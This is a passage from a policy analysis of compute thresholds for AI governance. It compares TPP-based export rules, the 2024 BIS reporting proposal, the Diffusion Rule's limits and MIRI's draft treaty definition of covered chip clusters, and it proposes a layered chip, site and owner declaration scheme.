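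Total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure that multiplies speed by bit length, avoids this problem. If the drafters had meant 16-bit operations, they could have written 1.6 billion TPP, and an H100 would have counted the same at either bit length.

The threshold would also have become outdated quickly. About 5,700 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which fit in 80 racks, together reach 10²⁰ operations a second at 8-bit precision.

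The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out a mandatory survey of AI developers in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), kept the figure of 10²⁰ but excluded sparse speeds and counted each multiply-accumulate as two operations. It still did not specify a bit length. It raised the minimum link speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data center.

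Companies would have notified BIS every quarter, including about clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. A company that no longer had anything to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds for models and clusters, and that all the reports would take 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, compared with an average of 26 hours for American reports under the Additional Protocol. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions about AI models, which covered safety tests and security.

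President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In a later order (Federal Register, 2025), he told officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked one. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the proposed rule as not finalized (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

### Limits for buyers and countries

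The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced, limited computing capacity by buyer and country rather than by site. The TPP figures below come from BIS and, for the first row, from *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters. The H100 figures are rounded and match those in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

| Limit in most countries | TPP | H100s | Rubins |
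|---|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 190 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 5,600 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 4,500 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 36,000 |

The limit for small buyers is the closest AI parallel to the limits in Annex II. It allowed any number of shipments as long as their total stayed below 26.9 million TPP, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Distributors were not eligible, and buyers had to notify BIS when they reached the limit. But the count restarted each calendar year, so a buyer could have received 1,700 H100s in December and another 1,700 in January.

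The limits for countries and approved companies applied to the installed base, meaning the chips a country or company has at a given time. This suits AI better than a yearly limit on imports, because a company can keep using chips it bought earlier. A company buying 1,600 H100s a year would stay below the yearly small-buyer limit but have 8,000 after five years.

However, BIS was inconsistent about how it would apply the limit for each country. It called 790 million TPP a cumulative limit for the whole period, but also planned to add up the licences "in a given calendar year". A country that received 400 million TPP in 2025 and another 400 million in 2026 would have exceeded a cumulative limit but not an annual one.

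Chips that a country or company lost, damaged or resold would no longer have counted. A dishonest buyer could therefore have reported working chips as broken and ordered more. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, avoids this by counting broken chips as working until officials certify their destruction.

BIS planned to raise the limit for an approved company eightfold by 2027, to keep it about a year behind the size of cluster needed for the most advanced models. A reporting threshold could rise on a similar schedule, but BIS had to guess three years ahead how fast clusters would grow.

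In 2026 the US government considered export rules based on the number of chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) described draft regulations that would have required American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* reported that up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received a simplified review, and 200,000 run by one company in one country would have received the strictest treatment. To qualify for an exemption, buyers would have had to run software that stops their chips from joining large clusters, according to TrendForce, which cited Reuters. The government later withdrew the draft, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

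The rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 sets a threshold for whole data centers, but it requires a licence rather than a declaration.

Governments have also used electricity as the unit. A July 2025 US order on building permits (Federal Register, 2025) covers data center projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Inspectors can measure power without identifying any chips, but the amount of computing each megawatt supports keeps growing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would have about ten times the computing capacity after five years of upgrades.

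### What an H100-equivalent measures

Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,840. The two figures describe the same capacity for the H100, but may not for other chips. For example, a chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits and performed 7,920 trillion operations a second at 4 bits would have a TPP of 7,920 × 4 = 31,680. It would count as two H100s by TPP but only one by its 16-bit speed. The draft uses TPP to add up the chips in a cluster, so this chip would count as two H100s there.

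Arithmetic speed matters most in training, when a chip performs many operations on each number it reads from memory. When a chip runs a finished model for a single user, it has to read nearly the whole model from memory to produce each word or piece of a word. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second, as the H100's does, the chip can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 70, or about 48, pieces a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

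| Chip | H100-equivalents by TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Most pieces of text a second for one user | H100-equivalents by memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 0.15 | 4,000 | 57 | 1.2 |
| H100 | 1 | 3,350 | 48 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 4,800 | 69 | 1.4 |
| MI325X | 1.3 | 6,000 | 86 | 1.8 |

If chips were counted by TPP, a government with 100,000 H20s would declare only 15,000 H100-equivalents, although each H20 is better than an H100 for this task. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the model once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again.

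An American tariff of January 2026 already uses both measures, covering chips within certain ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An AI declaration could list only chip models and quantities and leave the conversion to the inspectorate. Analysts could then apply one formula for training and another for running AI models, and recalculate old declarations when they improved either formula. Thresholds would still need a single formula, and TPP is probably the best available because a company can calculate it from a data sheet.

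### Why MIRI's draft stops at sixteen

Scher and colleagues would require governments to declare and monitor every "covered chip cluster", which they define as a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents in total. The chips belong to one set if they meet any of these conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second
- a network joins them to work on the same task

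Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exempt because they contain exactly 16 chips, but three such servers are covered. Two Rubin chips are also covered because each counts as 8.8 H100s, for a total of 17.6.

The draft's definition of AI chips can include hardware made for other purposes that someone could "effectively" repurpose. A gaming café with 38 RTX 5090 cards, each equivalent to about 0.42 H100s, could therefore be covered. Scher and colleagues don't discuss this case, but they want the limit to be high enough that ordinary people don't break it by accident. They note that few individuals own the equivalent of 16 H100s and that home internet connections are slower than 25 gigabits a second.

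They also chose 16 to fit the draft's limits on training. The draft would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. The time a run takes is:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use)

An unmonitored owner of 16 H100s, running them at 8 bits and half their peak speed, could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. At 16 bits, both runs would take twice as long.

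A higher threshold would be easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulties below 100. They accept that even a threshold of 16 chips might be too high and might have to fall to eight.

They also cite better algorithms as a reason to expect a lower limit. If algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to one after two and a half. The draft would restrict AI research partly to prevent such improvements. It would also let the head of its technical body change the threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China, as the initial members of the executive council,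 approved it. The IAEA's Director General has no such power over the Additional Protocol's annexes.

A threshold this low burdens small owners, but it makes splitting up clusters to avoid declaring them impractical. A government would have to divide 100,000 H100s into 6,250 separate groups of 16 to keep them out of the declarations. Under the American executive order, 100,000 H100s in a single data center were just below the threshold if their performance was measured at 16-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, dividing them equally between two data centers would have kept each one below it. The draft also forbids governments from breaking up clusters or moving chips between sites to avoid the rules.

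### Training across several sites

Splitting a cluster matters more because a company can train a large model across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) shows that this was already possible when the executive order was in force. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers. It used groups of 4,096 chips, and outsiders estimated that there were 12 to 19 groups, or about 49,000 to 78,000 chips in all. Meta trained its Llama 2 and 3 models in one or two data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia to work as one system.

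In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites then exchange their changes and continue from a combined version. The time each exchange takes depends on the size of the model and the speed of the link. For a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at 16 bits each, a site has to send 16 trillion bits, which takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second.

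If a training step takes ten seconds and each exchange of changes between sites takes 160, exchanging after every step leaves the chips waiting most of the time. If the sites exchange changes only every 500 steps, the chips work for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, and the waiting adds about 3 percent to the training time. Over a slower link of 25 gigabits a second, each exchange takes 640 seconds and adds about 13 percent. Less frequent exchanges may also make each step improve the model less, so the actual increase in training time could be larger.

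By 2024, researchers had shown that methods for dividing a training run among data centers work for small models, and in their 2024 paper Scher and Thiergart expected them to work for large ones. They argue that a government that wanted to break a treaty could afford to divide a run among 20 data centers even if this made it 30 percent more expensive. Wasil and colleagues also warn that satellites and other outside monitoring work less well when computing is spread across many smaller sites.

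A definition that requires a single data center is therefore easy to avoid. BIS may have recognised this when it dropped the requirement from its 2024 proposal. But the proposal kept a minimum link speed of 300 gigabits per second, so two sites with a 100-gigabit link between them would still have counted separately. It did not state whether to add up parallel links, so an operator might have avoided the limit by using two 200-gigabit links. MIRI's draft adds up all the links between servers.

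The draft's third condition, that a network joins the chips to work on the same task, sets no minimum network speed, so in principle it covers every kind of distributed training. But inspectors would have to prove what the chips were doing, which is much harder than checking the speed of a cable, especially if the sites exchanged data only every hour or two.

Drafters could avoid most of these problems by adding up chips by owner as well as by site. The 2026 draft export rule did this by counting the chips one company ran in one country. A company with 20 data centers would then be above the threshold even if no one could show that it had linked them.

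### Combining the units

A treaty can use more than one unit. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, Chaudhry (2024) commented on the 2024 proposal in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* and asked BIS to set up a chip registry to track large groups of hardware, in addition to the cluster reports. MIRI's draft also combines units. Its thresholds apply to clusters, but its register lists the chips in each cluster, with serial numbers where these exist.

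A less demanding version, with thresholds chosen only for illustration, could have three layers:

1. **Chips.** Companies keep the serial number of every accelerator they own. The government reports national totals for each model and says how many chips entered and left the country.
2. **Sites.** For each site above 16 million TPP, or about 1,000 H100s, the government reports the address, the owner and the number of chips of each model. It adds up each owner's smaller sites and reports the totals without addresses.
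3. **Large owners.** If an owner has more than 1.6 billion TPP in one country, the government also describes the links within and between that owner's sites and any expansion planned for the next six months.

Suppose a company has 60,000 H100s in one city, 45,000 in another and 500 in each of 12 offices. Under the 2023 executive order, the company would have had nothing to report if the chips' performance were counted at 16 bits. Under the layered rule, the government includes all 111,000 chips in its national total, gives the addresses of the two large sites and reports the offices together as 6,000 chips. The company's total is about 1.76 billion TPP, so the government also has to describe any link between the two cities.

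The layers also allow some checks that a single list would not. The totals for sites and small holdings should add up to the national total, apart from chips in warehouses, factories and shops. If the national total is 50,000 chips higher than the other two totals combined, inspectors can ask where those chips are. Assemblers' records would give them serial numbers to look for.

A complete register of chips and addresses would help spies and anyone planning an attack on a data center. Under this design the serial numbers would stay with the companies. Each company could give the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of its list, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match if someone changed the list. Inspectors could then ask for part of the list during a visit and check that the company had not changed it since. Governments would probably still want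 exceptions for military sites, and every exception would make the national totals less useful.

A treaty could introduce the layers gradually. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. This would give inspectors time to prepare, but it would also give a government that wanted to hide chips time to move them to smaller sites.

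The rule also has to specify who reports. One company may own the chips, another may run the building and a third may rent the computing. If all three reported, the same chips would be counted three times. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS required the owner to apply and to disclose who else was involved in running the data center. A declaration could likewise require the owner to report the count and name the operator.

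Owners could try to stay below the third threshold by dividing their chips among subsidiaries. For companies based in the United States or a close ally, BIS counted the chips of parent and subsidiary companies together, and a treaty could do the same. It would be harder to deal with two unrelated companies, each with 60,000 H100s, that agreed to train a model together. Neither would reach 1.6 billion TPP, so their governments would not have to describe the link between the companies unless the inspectorate asked.
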